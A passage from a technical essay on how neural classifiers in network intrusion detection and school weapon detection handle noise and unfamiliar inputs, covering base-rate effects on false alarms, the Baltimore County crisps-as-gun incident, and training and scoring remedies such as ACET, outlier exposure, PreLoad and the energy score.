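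*FLINT* (Shuvo, Ashik and Hossain, 2026) reports a worse result for softmax. The classifier belongs to an attacker, who listens to a 5G base station's unencrypted scheduling messages to work out which type of neural network a device is helping to train. It distinguished three types with a macro-F1 of 0.930 (F1 combines the share of real cases found with the share of detections that are right, and macro-F1 averages it over the classes). With a confidence threshold set to accept about 90% of known signals, the classifier also wrongly accepted 88.9% of unknown ones, which came from other network designs and unrelated traffic.

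Accepting 90% of signals at random would have worked about as well, so confidence contained almost no information about whether a signal was known. Shuvo and colleagues call the test exploratory, and their classifier is only partly neural. It uses logistic regression to combine a recurrent network with two sets of decision trees.

For industrial control systems, results depend heavily on the dataset. *Known Meets Unknown*, whose first author is a different Zhao, made half the classes in each of three traffic datasets unknown and compared several rejection methods. These are the shares of unknown inputs that four of them failed to detect:

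| Method | SCADA | GAS | ELECTRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenMax | 20.3% | 46.3% | 51.3% |
| OVRN-CD | 0.1% | 83.6% | 19.0% |
| PostMax | 0.0% | 68.8% | 2.1% |
| The paper's own method | 0.0% | 11.3% | 0.0% |

OVRN-CD, which gives each class its own yes/no network, missed about one unknown input in a thousand on the SCADA dataset but five in six on another, so testing on SCADA alone would not have revealed the problem. The new method's results are probably optimistic, because it trains its later stages on test inputs that its first stage flagged as unknown, and its settings come from validation data that included examples of the unknown classes. Operators would not have such examples before a real new attack.

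An intrusion detector can also fail in the opposite direction. *A Novel Contrastive Loss for Zero-Day Network Intrusion Detection* (Wilkie, Hindy and colleagues, 2026) explains that a classifier trained on benign traffic and known attacks tends to miss new attacks. An anomaly detector trained only on benign traffic can catch them, but it also flags new kinds of benign traffic. For example, traffic from a software update might pass the classifier but set off false alarms in the anomaly detector.

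None of these tests covers malware classifiers, which may have to classify files of random bytes or damaged copies of real programs. A classifier that relies on a program's headers and imported functions may have nothing to measure in random bytes, so its output would depend on how its designers handled missing values. One that reads raw bytes would score the file like any other. Rates from biometrics or network traffic are weak evidence about either kind of classifier.

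### What a held-out error rate covers

Let a(x) be 1 if an authentication system accepts the feature vector x and 0 if it rejects it. The false positive rate and the volume of the acceptance region are both averages of a(x), but over different inputs:

FPR = ∫ a(x) · p_others(x) dx

volume of A_f = ∫ a(x) dx

Both integrals run over the whole cube, and p_others(x) is the density of other people's samples. The classifier's answers affect neither the training loss nor the false positive rate where that density is zero, which for faces is nearly the entire cube. Testing the system on more people wouldn't change that.

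A similar gap can appear between two sets of real inputs. Sharma and colleagues split a collection of 5G traffic into training and test sets in two ways. Their network reached a macro-F1 of 0.992 with a random split, which put traffic from the same recordings in both sets, but only 0.567 when they kept each recording entirely in one set. A simple decision tree that saw only the recording's identifier scored 0.983 with the random split. On another collection, keeping each recording in one set made no difference, but testing only on servers absent from training lowered macro-F1 from 0.780 to 0.588.

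Tests on known classes can also hide differences between detectors. Wilkie and colleagues report that their new intrusion detector improved on earlier models' AUROC by only 0.000065 for known attacks, but by 0.061 for attacks absent from training.

Where an operator has measured both rates, the effect of noise on a live system is easy to estimate. If a share r of illegitimate login attempts is noise and the rest come from ordinary impostors, the system wrongly accepts

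(1 − r) · FPR + r · (volume of A_f)

of them. For the random forest on faces, noise in 10% of those attempts would raise false acceptance from 3% to 10.5%. With accidental noise r may well stay small, but an attacker who can reach the interface can make it 1.

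## What false positives cost security teams and the people they stop

In a company, the person who deals with a false alarm is usually an analyst in the security operations centre (SOC), the team that investigates the organisation's security alerts. In a school, it may be a safety officer, the principal or the police. The share of their work spent on false alarms depends on the detector's error rates, but even more on how rare real threats are.

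### Precision with noise as a separate stream

The base rate is the share of all inputs that are real threats, and precision is the share of alarms that are. Noise can trigger alarms at a very different rate from other harmless inputs, so it needs its own term. Three kinds of input reach the detector:

- attacks, a share π of all inputs, which trigger an alarm at rate t
- noise inputs, a share ν, which trigger an alarm at rate n
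- all other benign inputs, the remaining 1 − π − ν, which trigger an alarm at rate f

Multiplying each share by its rate gives the alarms that each kind contributes per input, so

precision = πt / (πt + νn + (1 − π − ν)f)

Suppose there is no noise, and a detector catches 95% of attacks and raises a false alarm on 0.1% of benign inputs. Its precision is 99.9% if half of all inputs are attacks, but only 1.9% if one input in 50,000 is an attack.

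Stefan Axelsson made this argument about intrusion detection in 2000. He used the term "base-rate fallacy" for judging an alarm by the detector's accuracy while forgetting how rare attacks are. *Defending Retrieval-Augmented Intrusion Detection Against Knowledge Poisoning and Prompt Injection* (Apurba, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) summarises his conclusion that, at realistic traffic volumes, even a 1% false positive rate produces thousands of false alarms a day and makes many detectors unusable in practice.

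### A worked day

In a hypothetical day of 1,000,000 events, 20 are attacks, and the detector catches 19 of them. Another 1,000 are noise inputs. The remaining 998,980 are benign and trigger a false alarm 0.1% of the time, which adds 999 alarms. An analyst spends five minutes on each alarm.

| Share of noise that triggers an alarm | Alarms from noise | All alarms | Precision | Analyst time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
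| 0% | 0 | 1,018 | 1.9% | 85 hours |
| 0.1%, like other benign events | 1 | 1,019 | 1.9% | 85 hours |
| 45% | 450 | 1,468 | 1.3% | 122 hours |
| 80% | 800 | 1,818 | 1.0% | 151 hours |

The detector catches the same 19 attacks in every row. The number of analysts needed, working eight-hour shifts, grows from about 11 to 19, and the extra eight spend their whole shift on noise. Since classifiers tend to assign noise to a few classes, as the digit network did, a real detector could match any row in this table, including the first.

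Noise matters more as the detector raises fewer false alarms on other benign events. If engineers cut the false alarm rate on ordinary benign events from 0.1% to 0.01%, and noise behaves like those events, the day's alarms fall to 119 and precision rises to 16%. But if 80% of noise still triggers an alarm, there are 919 alarms and precision is 2.1%. With that much noise triggering alarms, even a detector that never raised a false alarm on any other benign event would have a precision of at most 2.3% (19 of 819 alarms).

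The 1,000 noise inputs are an assumption, and a small number for video. A broken camera recording 25 frames per second produces that many in 40 seconds. But an alarm system that groups repeated alarms from one camera would show those frames as a single case, so 1,000 noise inputs from different sources would take far longer to review than 1,000 from one source.

Noise hardly changes the total number of alarms from a detector that already has a high false alarm rate. *NetVAD* (Fürst, Levi and Steindl, 2026) trained a neural network to reconstruct benign network traffic and raises an alarm when it reconstructs traffic badly. The researchers chose the alarm threshold on labelled examples with the false positive rate capped at 5%, which they describe as operational. On the invented day, a 5% rate would produce about 50,000 alarms with a precision of 0.04%. If 80% of the noise triggered alarms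 too, the total would rise by less than 2%.

On one of its two test sets, NetVAD had a precision of 99.9%, caught 96.2% of attacks and had a false positive rate of 5.02%. Those figures are possible together only if the test set contained roughly 50 attack flows for every benign one. To estimate what share of alarms will be real, an operator has to recalculate precision using the proportion of attacks in their own network's traffic.

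### What security teams record

Real alert data can be even more lopsided than the invented day. Teuwen, Baggen and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effect of Ruleset Tuning and Data Imbalance*, obtained 24.5 million alerts that a SOC had collected from an educational institution's network over about five weeks in 2022. None was related to a security incident, so the researchers replayed traffic from ten successful attacks, which added 616 alerts, or about one in 40,000.

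The original alerts, about 660,000 a day, came from Suricata, which compares traffic with written rules and doesn't rely on a neural network. At five minutes each, one day's alerts would take 55,000 hours to review, so no team could examine them one by one. A new detector would therefore add alerts to a queue that may already be far longer than analysts can read.

The 24.5 million alerts weren't necessarily all mistakes. The SOC labeled alerts related to successful attacks "incident" and everything else "non-incident", so an alert about a real attack that failed could get the same label as an alert about a harmless software update. The detector was right about the failed attack, but neither alert was worth escalating. When a security team reports that nearly all its alerts are false positives, it may be counting both kinds.

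Industry-wide figures are harder to interpret. Moran (2026), in *Risk-Averse Alert Prioritization for IDS Using Subnormal Gaussian Fuzzy Models*, cites surveys in which a typical company's intrusion detection system produces at least 10,000 alerts a day, more than half of them false. Spending five minutes on each of 5,000 false alerts would take 417 hours a day, or the eight-hour shifts of 52 analysts. Few companies could spare that many, so analysts must spend much less time on each alert or leave many unread. Moran also cites a finding that 64% of SOC teams describe themselves as overwhelmed by false positives, but this measures how teams feel about their workload, and that would depend on staffing as well as the number of false alarms.

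According to Moran's summary, the qualitative study *99% False Positives* (Alahmadi et al., 2022) found that SOC analysts regard checking alerts as tedious work that leads to burnout. The analysts wanted more reliable alerts that are easier to explain and come with more context. The study didn't measure an error rate, so its title isn't evidence that 99% of alerts in the industry are false.

None of these figures separates alerts caused by noise or unfamiliar inputs from other alerts. A SOC labels an alert by what it turned out to mean for the organisation, and an analyst who closes one as "non-incident" has no reason to record whether the input resembled the detector's training data. The worked-day example can show how the time spent on noise depends on how much noise arrives and how often it triggers an alert, but it can't show that noise takes up a large share of any real team's time.

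### How teams cope, and what they lose by it

Analysts under this pressure often ignore alerts, disable rules or pass alerts to colleagues, according to Moran. Each response saves time but can let a real attack through.

SOCs routinely disable rules. The one that Teuwen and colleagues worked with switched off noisy rules, sometimes for one machine and sometimes for the whole network, and refined its selection over time. Applying such filters to the data removed many false positives. The measure of imbalance was within 0.00005 of its maximum in the unfiltered data and within 0.02 after the most aggressive filtering. Teuwen and colleagues conclude that this tuning could also help the software that sorts alerts afterwards. However, it reduces coverage, because a disabled rule can no longer detect the attacks it was written for.

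A security team can mute one of a neural detector's labels, although it has no individual rules to disable. If the detector labels most noise inputs "port scan", muting that label removes those false alerts from the queue, along with every correct port scan alert.

Raising the alarm threshold is another option, but it works poorly when the network is confident on noise. Suppose that on the hypothetical day a higher threshold cuts false alarms on ordinary events from 999 to 500 and attacks caught from 19 to 16. If all 800 noise alarms score high enough to remain, the team still receives over 1,300 alarms, and precision rises only from 1.0% to 1.2%.

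Confidence can also decide the order in which analysts read alerts. Moran proposes a priority score of

R = c + κσ log h

where c is the severity of the attack, σ is the uncertainty about that severity, h is the confidence in the detection, and κ sets how cautious the organisation is. The logarithm is to base 10, so it is negative whenever h is below 1, and low confidence pushes an alert down the queue. Take two alerts with c = 9, σ = 1.8 and κ = 1. A noise input with a confidence of 0.99 scores 8.99, and a real attack with a confidence of 0.60 scores 8.60. If h came directly from a network's softmax output, analysts would therefore read the noise first. Increasing κ would widen the gap.

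Automated sorting doesn't always remove work either. Teuwen and colleagues studied DeepCASE, which groups alerts by the events that preceded them on the same machine and gives new alerts the label of the nearest group. It leaves an alert unlabeled if its neural network isn't confident enough, the sequence contains a type of event absent from training, or the alert is too far from every group. An analyst must then classify the alert by hand. Rejecting unfamiliar inputs is much safer than forcing a label on them, but it creates work for the analysts whose time the software was supposed to save.

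Some designs act without waiting for an analyst. The system that Apurba and colleagues describe blocks traffic labelled as an exploit, shellcode or a backdoor, slows down traffic labelled as a denial-of-service attack, and only logs and reports traffic labelled as a worm or a scan. People can override its decisions. The harm from a false positive therefore depends on its label, and the same garbled flow could be blocked or only logged and reported.

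Blocking a single noise input does little harm, because it contains nothing anyone needs. Blocking its source may do more harm, for instance when a faulty sensor that occasionally sends garbage also sends useful readings. Blocking an unfamiliar input usually stops someone from doing something legitimate. If a classifier labels a new payroll application as a backdoor, staff can't use it until someone notices the block and reverses it. Attackers can also trigger alarms deliberately to waste a security team's time and attention.

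### A bag of crisps in Baltimore County

The Doritos alarm at Kenwood High School is one of the best-documented false alarms from an AI detector. Baltimore County Public Schools has a three-year, $2.6 million contract with Omnilert, whose software searches the district's camera images for guns. Omnilert's staff review flagged images first. If they forward one, the district's safety staff either validate the alert, which means calling the police, or cancel it.

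On 20 October 2025, this process took about two minutes to reach the right answer. It then failed to stop the police from coming, as the timeline from Baltimore County Public Schools (2025) shows:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 7:04 p.m. | Omnilert sends an alert from Kenwood High School |
| 7:05–7:06 p.m. | Two district safety officials and a police liaison review the alert and cancel it |
| 7:17 p.m. | The principal reports the alert to the school resource officer, who calls the local police precinct |
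| 7:23 p.m. | The first officer arrives, responding to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon |

Three people had already rejected the uncertain detection before it reached the officers as a report of a weapon. *School's AI Surveillance System Flagged Student's Bag of Doritos as a Gun* (Simpson, 2026) recounts the students' complaint, which says that at least six police cars pulled up and eight officers, several with guns drawn, ran towards four teenagers. They forced the boys to their knees, handcuffed and searched them. One officer later thanked them for not running away, because "that would have been a real problem."

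Maryland's Office of the Inspector General for Education investigated and published its findings that November. The Baltimore Banner reports that 15 people had received the alert, five from the school system and ten from the police. The principal opened it from a text message, paused the video and enlarged the image. The investigators said someone zooming in on a phone could easily overlook the text message cancelling the alert. They recommended reviewing how many people receive alerts, replacing text messages with Omnilert's app, and holding training twice a year. The district said it had trained administrators before switching the system on, but the investigators couldn't confirm this because nobody could produce attendance records.

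The investigators found no racial bias in the software, which they said responds to objects, not race. The grandfather of Taki Allen, the student with the crisps, disagrees. He also asks whether the principal would have called for help if the boys had been white. Reviewing the software could not settle that question, because it is about people's decisions.

The accounts of what triggered the alarm partly agree. The Baltimore Banner's *Baltimore County school gun detection system mistook a bag of chips* reports an Omnilert spokesman's explanation that the lighting, the bag's colours and the way Allen held it made it look like a gun. The inspector general's report attributes the alert to the position and angle of his hand, with an unidentified item extending slightly beyond his fingers. Allen saw the image and said it looked like a bag of chips. Either way, the camera recorded a real object,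 not noise.

The New Republic's *Cops Detained Teens at Gunpoint After AI Misidentified Bag of Chips* notes that Omnilert had advertised its software as able to distinguish guns from phones, tools and other everyday objects. Omnilert has not made its training data or loss function public, so nobody outside the company can check whether the bag was an unfamiliar input or whether cross-entropy contributed to the error.

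### How often the county's alarms are false

The inspector general found that Omnilert had sent staff thousands of alerts since the district bought the system in 2023, and that fewer than 1% required a call to the police. The students' lawsuit, citing the same report, describes more than 99% of alerts as false positives, according to WSVN's *Maryland high students filed lawsuit after chips bag triggered armed police response*. That is a stronger claim, because an alert that correctly identified a gun posing no threat, such as one on a police officer's belt, would not require a call to the police but would not be a false positive either.

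The students' lawyer told WMAR-2 News that the county has 12 false positives a day (*Students sue Baltimore County schools, police*). The figure comes from one side in a lawsuit, but it is reasonably consistent with the inspector general's "thousands", since 12 a day for two years would be 8,760.

That many false alarms can come from a very low error rate per image. The inspector general's report lists 9,500 cameras. If the software examined one frame per second from each, it would process about 821 million frames a day, and 12 false alarms would be one per 68 million frames. The worked example assumed a false alarm rate tens of thousands of times higher. Even at the lower rate, nearly every alert can be false, because real guns so rarely appear in view of a school camera.

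Twelve alerts a day also take little time to check. If three officials each spent two minutes on every alert, they would spend 72 minutes a day in total for the whole county. The serious harm comes from the rare alert that somebody mishandles. Allen started therapy and avoids the benches where the police stopped him, according to The Baltimore Banner, and the students' lawyer says they have flashbacks and nightmares.

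### The lawsuit and the vendor's response

The four students sued on 17 November 2026. Their claims include unreasonable search and seizure, false imprisonment and negligence, and the defendants include Omnilert, the school board, the principal and the police. They want damages and an order stopping the district from using Omnilert until it improves its training and procedures. No court has ruled on the claims.

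In 2025, Omnilert and the school district said the system had worked as intended. That was true in the narrow sense that it flagged a possible gun and people then checked the image. After the lawsuit, Omnilert apologised and told TMZ that what happened to the students "should not have happened" (*Baltimore School District Stands by A.I. Gun Detection System After Doritos Mix-Up*, 2026). The district still uses the software in all its schools.

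Len Kamdang, a lawyer for the students, places much of the blame on the people involved. In Kelleher's *AI mistook a bag of chips for a gun*, he says that all the officers had photographs of one of the boys holding the bag, and that people let AI "substitute for their judgment". If the officers did have the photographs, a better classifier would have prevented this alarm but would not have stopped people from treating alerts as fact.

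### Other detectors in schools

The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported failures, lists another Omnilert alarm from November 2025, which led Parkville High School to move students. ZeroEyes, a competitor whose software also searches camera images, caused a lockdown at a Florida school after mistaking a clarinet for a gun. Undark's *As More Schools Turn to AI Weapons Detection, Questions Persist* includes a clarinet among the harmless objects that such systems have mistaken for guns. ZeroEyes staff in a remote centre check each image before the company contacts the police, so when a false alarm causes a lockdown, a person has usually also misread the image or been worried by it.

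ZeroEyes told Undark that it has identified more than 1,000 "fake and real guns". That total is a poor measure of how many threats the company has found, because identifying a toy gun counts as a success. A school might well want to know about a realistic toy, but the toy shouldn't be counted as a prevented threat.

Hempfield Area High School in Pennsylvania tried a weapons detector that uses Wi-Fi signals instead of cameras. Its sensors measure how people and the things they carry disturb the signals, and software searches the measurements for patterns that suggest a hidden weapon. TechSpot's *Pennsylvania high school disables AI weapons detector* (2026) reports that the school switched it off after it repeatedly flagged binders, metal water bottles and battery packs. CurvePoint, the developer, says the school was a test site, not an operational deployment. The district will get a refund.

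The school had hoped for 95% accuracy, but its superintendent said the detector fell far short. Even that target might have been too low. If 1,000 students without weapons arrive in the morning, a detector that is right 95% of the time raises 50 false alarms. Accuracy is also a poor target when weapons are rare, because a detector that never raised an alarm would score 100% that morning.

Baltimore City's school system is separate from Baltimore County's and uses a different vendor, Evolv, which makes scanners that people walk past at the entrance. The city has them in 27 high schools. Parker and Pryce, reporting for The Baltimore Sun, put the deal at $5.5 million. According to CBS News' *False alarms, cost with AI weapons detection system in schools*, school officials told a council committee that the scanners process 14,000 entries each morning and that about 30% trigger alerts, nearly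 all for items such as laptops, cans and drink containers. The scanners found no weapons in one school year and one BB gun in the next.

That is about 4,200 alerts every morning, or 155 per school. If each takes 30 seconds to resolve, staff spend a total of 35 hours on them before lessons begin. Over a 180-day school year, there would be about 756,000 alerts, an average of 54 per student. A student who carries a laptop every day might trigger many more.

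A company that sells scanners to schools is familiar with laptops and water bottles, so these alerts more likely come from objects that resemble weapons to the scanner than from objects missing from its training data. Evolv's training data and loss aren't public either, though. The officials described nothing to suggest that noise was involved.

A city school official described the scanners as a deterrent, citing how few weapons staff find. The scanners may deter students, but staff would also find few weapons if students had rarely brought them in the first place or if the scanners had missed them. The US Federal Trade Commission alleged that Evolv's scanners had failed to detect weapons in several schools while flagging harmless items.

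### A missed weapon and a false alarm

Omnilert defends its many alerts on the grounds that "missing a real gun is the worst possible outcome." Decision theory gives this argument a precise form. Let p be the probability that an image shows a real threat, M the cost of missing one and F the cost of a false alarm. Raising an alarm is worthwhile when the expected cost of staying silent is higher:

pM > (1 − p)F, or p > F / (F + M)

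If missing a gun does 10,000 times as much harm as a false alarm, the system should raise an alarm whenever the probability of a gun exceeds about 0.01%. Most of its alarms would then be false, but the school would still be right to want them. A detector can therefore be well tuned even if 99% of its alarms are false.

The value of F depends on what people do with the alarm. For the Baltimore City scanners, F is mostly a short delay and a look at a student's laptop. For the county's cameras, F is the cost of a review, plus the cost of an armed response times the chance that one follows by mistake. Suppose each of the 15 people who receive an alert has a one in 100,000 chance of missing its cancellation and setting off a police response. With 12 false alarms a day, armed officers would confront somebody by mistake about once every 556 days. With three recipients, it would happen about once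 every seven and a half years. The software's error rate would be the same in both cases, so the inspector general's recommendation about recipients could be as valuable as a better classifier.

The formula also requires p to be a real probability, and a network's confidence score can be far from the true probability on inputs unlike its training data. According to the complaint, the crisps alert was rated 90%. If ratings that high are common in the county, they can't mean that nine out of ten of these alerts show a dangerous gun, because fewer than 1% of all alerts needed the police. An official who reads "90%" on a phone has no easy way to know this.

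More false alarms are justified only if they come with fewer missed weapons. In January 2025, a 17-year-old student at Antioch High School in Nashville fired ten shots in the cafeteria within 17 seconds. He killed a 16-year-old girl, wounded another student and then killed himself. The school had Omnilert, but the company confirmed to Undark that the gun never came into view of a camera running the software. A lower threshold would not have helped that day, and it would have produced more false alarms the rest of the time. A metal detector at the door or more cameras running the software might have made a difference.

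In Utica, New York, a student carried a hunting knife past Evolv's scanners in 2022 and later stabbed a classmate, according to police. The school district replaced the scanners with ordinary metal detectors. In a 2024 settlement, the Federal Trade Commission barred Evolv from making unsupported claims about its products and required it to let schools cancel their contracts. Evolv's technology has also caught real weapons, including a loaded gun in a student's backpack, so its alerts have some value to weigh against the checks on laptops.

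Beidi Dong, a criminologist at George Mason University who has studied gun detection algorithms, told Undark that they work well from a scientific standpoint but that nobody yet knows how well they work in real schools. There is little or no evidence that any of them has prevented a shooting. A district that accepts thousands of false alarms to avoid missing a gun has almost no data on how many more guns it finds as a result.

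## Ways to lower confidence on noise, and what they give up

Adding noise to the training data lowered one CIFAR-10 network's mean confidence on noise from 82.5% to 10.0%, the lowest value possible with ten classes. Its error rate on ordinary photographs stayed at 8.87%. But its confidence on photographs from CIFAR-100, which show other kinds of objects, fell only from 76.4% to 76.1%. Other remedies also work on some out-of-distribution inputs and not on others, and several require extra computation or wrongly reject ordinary inputs.

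### Training on noise

Standard training has no penalty for confidence on noise, so the most direct remedy is to add one. Confidence-enhancing data augmentation (CEDA), which Hein and colleagues propose in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, minimises

L_CE + λ · mean over noise z of [max_k log p_k(z)]

L_CE is the cross-entropy on ordinary images, and the added term is the logarithm of the network's confidence on a noise image z. With ten classes, a confidence of 0.825 adds log 0.825 = −0.19 to the loss, while equal probabilities add log 0.1 = −2.30, the lowest possible value. Hein and colleagues set λ to 1, so half of every training batch was noise. The two terms rarely conflict because random pixels almost never form a photograph.

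CEDA lowers confidence only on the noise images it happens to draw, and other images close to them can still receive high confidence. Adversarial confidence-enhanced training (ACET) therefore searches around each noise image and penalises the worst image it finds:

L_CE + λ · mean over noise z of [max over u near z of max_k log p_k(u)]

"Near" means within 0.3 per pixel, as in the test search described earlier, but the training search takes 40 steps instead of 200. These are the mean confidences of the CIFAR-10 networks:

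| Input | Standard | CEDA | ACET |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs | 94.9% | 94.6% | 94.8% |
| Noise | 82.5% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| Searched noise | 100.0% | 98.5% | 11.2% |
| House numbers | 80.0% | 32.7% | 26.3% |
| CIFAR-100 photographs | 76.4% | 76.1% | 76.4% |
| Classrooms | 73.8% | 73.5% | 74.5% |

ACET solves the problem of noise found by search, at least for this search. Neither method helps with CIFAR-100 photographs. With all three networks, a confidence threshold that accepts 95% of ordinary photographs would also accept 71% to 72% of the CIFAR-100 photographs. Hein and colleagues suggest that confidence is harder to lower on images whose structure resembles the training data.

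ACET's search takes 40 steps, each with a forward and a backward pass through the network, so an ACET batch takes roughly 20 times as much computation as a CEDA batch. Any loss of accuracy is usually small. The largest relative change was on MNIST, where CEDA raised the error rate from 0.51% to 0.74%, or 23 extra mistakes per 10,000 digits.

ACET networks are still ReLU networks, so their confidence can approach 100% as inputs are scaled up. On CIFAR-10, ACET raised the median scale at which the network reached 99.9% confidence on noise from 8.1 to 45.3, but on CIFAR-100 the median stayed at 9.9.

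Equal probabilities are also an awkward training target for a threat detector, because a two-class gun detector would then give static a 50% probability of "gun". Static would not set off an alarm at a threshold of 90%, but every frame of it would at the 0.01% threshold from the earlier cost calculation. Engineers can avoid this by labelling noise "no gun" during training, much as the biometric remedy labelled random vectors "reject". The detector would then give no sign that a camera had failed, so the cameras would need separate monitoring.

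### Training on real outliers

Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, use real data from unrelated sources instead of noise. They also train the classifier to make its softmax probabilities more equal on this extra data. They report that this improves anomaly detection on image and text tasks, including for kinds of anomaly absent from the extra data.

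The outliers must exclude the classes the network is meant to recognize. A stray photograph of a dog would train a CIFAR-10 network to give low confidence on dogs, which are one of its classes. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore released a set of 300,000 images with those belonging to CIFAR classes removed. A security team would need an equivalent set of traffic or camera images, and an unnoticed attack among them would train the detector to give low confidence on that attack.

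A related approach gives the network an extra output for "none of these" and trains it to choose that output for outliers. With an ordinary extra output, the result on very large inputs depends partly on chance, because its logit, like the others, grows at a constant rate as the input is scaled up. Rashid and colleagues tested five such CIFAR-100 networks on noise multiplied by 10,000. On average, the networks let through 20% of the noise images, with an error bar of 20 points, which is consistent with four networks rejecting every image and one rejecting none.

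Their own design, PreLoad, makes the extra logit grow faster. If G(x) is the list of features from the last hidden layer, the extra logit is

f_none(x) = w · G(x)² + b

The square applies to each feature separately and every weight in w is positive, so the extra class's logit grows with the square of the features, while the known classes' logits grow only in proportion to them. Suppose the only feature is g, a known class has the logit 2g, and the extra class has 0.1g². At g = 5 the logits are 10 and 2.5, so the known class gets a probability of 0.9994. At g = 20 they are equal, and at g = 30 they are 60 and 90, so the extra class, "none of these", gets nearly all the probability.

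Rashid and colleagues prove that for ReLU networks, under a mild condition, the extra class eventually has the highest probability as an input is scaled up in almost any direction. For other networks, they prove only that confidence in a known class doesn't tend to 1, so it could still level off at 0.9999. PreLoad rejected all noise at a scale of 10,000 on all five image datasets.

The guarantee doesn't cover noise with valid pixel values. Such noise may well produce small features, as Kang and colleagues found for many unfamiliar inputs, and squaring small features adds little to the extra logit. PreLoad then depends on what it learned from the outlier images. The following FPR@95 figures are averages over five runs, with networks trained on the 300,000 outliers in the last two columns:

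| Training data | OOD images | Standard | Outlier exposure | PreLoad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Uniform noise | 76.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | Smoothed noise | 40.4% | 16.3% | 3.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 photographs | 58.8% | 33.4% | 27.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | Uniform noise | 96.6% | 41.0% | 0.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | Smoothed noise | 72.7% | 60.4% | 24.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 photographs | 79.2% | 80.7% | 80.5% |

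Training on real outliers, called outlier exposure, helped the CIFAR-10 network with CIFAR-100 photographs, which training on noise had not done. It helped less with noise: the CIFAR-100 network still accepted 41% of uniform noise, and results varied widely between runs. An engineer who wants protection from both kinds of input could train on real outliers and noise together, though neither study tested that combination.

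None of the methods helped the CIFAR-100 network with CIFAR-10 photographs. Adding PreLoad to a trained network and fine-tuning it for ten epochs worsened the result to 88.9%.

An extra class can also take probability away from the other classes when an ordinary input is of poor quality. When Rashid and colleagues added increasingly severe distortions to CIFAR-10 photographs, calibration worsened most in the standard network and second most in the ordinary extra-class network. It worsened least with outlier exposure. Distorted photographs may look like outliers, which could be a problem for a camera that has to work at dusk.

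### Building limits into the network

Logit normalisation removes the incentive for logits to grow during training. It divides the list of logits f by its length and by a constant τ:

f' = f / (τ‖f‖)

With τ = 0.1, normalisation turns logits of 4, 1 and 0 into 9.7, 2.4 and 0, giving a confidence of 99.9%. Doubling the original logits doesn't change this result, so the network can no longer reduce its loss by scaling them up. But logits of 0.004, 0.001 and 0 also produce 99.9%, where an ordinary softmax would give almost equal probabilities. If noise produces small logits, normalising them can therefore raise confidence. Engineers can avoid this by normalising only during training, but nothing in the loss makes the logits small for noise.

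*Finite Gaussian Neurons* limits each unit to a region of its input space instead. Felix Grezes multiplies the unit's normal output by

exp(−‖x − c‖² / σ²)

where c is the unit's centre and σ sets its width. At a distance of σ from the centre the factor is 0.37, and at 3σ it is 0.0001. Grezes reports that these networks were always less confident than ordinary ones on random images, while remaining accurate and confident on real digits. He also found limitations on a harder task, recognising spoken words.

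Engineers can convert an existing network with little effort by choosing a σ large enough to preserve its behaviour on its own data. A σ that large would also preserve its behaviour on any noise no further from the centres than the data is. The protection therefore depends on how much retraining reduces σ.

A certified bound is a proof that confidence stays below some value for every input in a region. ACET's 11.2% is the highest average confidence one search found, and a better search might find a higher one. One way to prove such a bound is to calculate the range of values each unit could take. In the small ReLU network used earlier, the logits are max(0, x1 + x2 − 1) and max(0, x1 − x2). If both inputs lie between 0.4 and 0.6, each logit lies between 0 and 0.2. Their difference is at most 0.2, so no input in that square can have a confidence above 0.55.

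In a deep network, the calculated ranges widen from layer to layer because the method assumes all units can reach their extremes at once, even if no input could cause this. The resulting bound may be too high to be useful. Hein and colleagues wrote in 2018 that robustness guarantees were reasonable only for small networks. A separate, smaller network that only has to recognise OOD inputs is therefore an attractive addition. A certificate for the region around a noise image still doesn't limit confidence on unfamiliar photographs.

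### Thresholds and temperature

Rejection rules do not change the trained classifier. The simplest one, a confidence threshold, fails when the network's confidence is as high on noise as on ordinary inputs.

Dividing the logits by a temperature T can improve the score by changing how inputs rank. For large T, confidence is approximately

1/K + (largest logit − average logit) / (K · T)

Changing the temperature T can change which of two inputs has the higher confidence. At T = 1, an input with logits of 8, 4 and 0 has a confidence of 0.982, slightly lower than the 0.987 for an input with logits of 5, 0 and 0. At T = 100, the first input has the higher confidence, at 0.347 compared with 0.345. Temperature alone doesn't help a two-class detector, because its confidence depends only on the gap between two logits, and dividing every gap by the same number preserves their order.

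ODIN, a method from Liang and colleagues, combines a high temperature with a small change to each input in the direction that raises confidence. It improves somewhat on plain softmax for photographs, but it doesn't fix unlimited confidence on very large inputs.

### The energy score

The energy score from the traffic tests comes from *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2020), which defines it with a minus sign:

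E(x) = −log sum_k exp(f_k(x))

Large logits give a low energy, and the rule rejects inputs whose energy is too high. The camera classifier's logits of 4, 1 and 0 have an energy of −log 58.32 = −4.07. Logits of −96, −99 and −100 give the same softmax probabilities but have an energy of 95.93.

Confidence and energy, E(x), are closely related, since log confidence = E(x) + the largest logit. Adding the largest logit cancels the information about the overall level of the logits. In one of Liu and colleagues' examples, an ordinary image and a picture of a house number had confidences of 1.0 and 0.99 but energies of −11.19 and −7.11.

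Salehi and colleagues note that cross-entropy training tends to lower the energy of ordinary inputs. The loss doesn't require this, but gradient descent usually does it. If a ten-class network gives the correct class a probability of 0.5 and splits the rest evenly, gradient descent pushes the correct logit up by 0.5 for every 0.056 that it pushes each of the others down. This increases the sum of the logits' exponentials, so the energy falls.

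Liu and colleagues published these FPR@95 figures with their code. They are averages over several sets of unfamiliar images, with no noise among them:

| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 51.0% | 80.4% |
| ODIN | 35.7% | 74.6% |
| Energy score | 33.0% | 73.6% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 37.1% | 54.6% |
| Outlier exposure | 8.5% | 58.1% |
| Energy score with extra training | 3.3% | 47.6% |

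Using the energy score instead of softmax requires no retraining and reduces the share of OOD images accepted by 18 percentage points on CIFAR-10, but by only 7 on CIFAR-100. The NeurIPS (2020) meta-review of the energy score paper recommended acceptance and encouraged tests on more network designs and on data other than images. Sharma and colleagues ran one such test on traffic data, and the energy score again beat softmax.

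The extra training uses outlier images and two limits, m_in and m_out. It penalises ordinary inputs with energy above m_in and outliers with energy below m_out:

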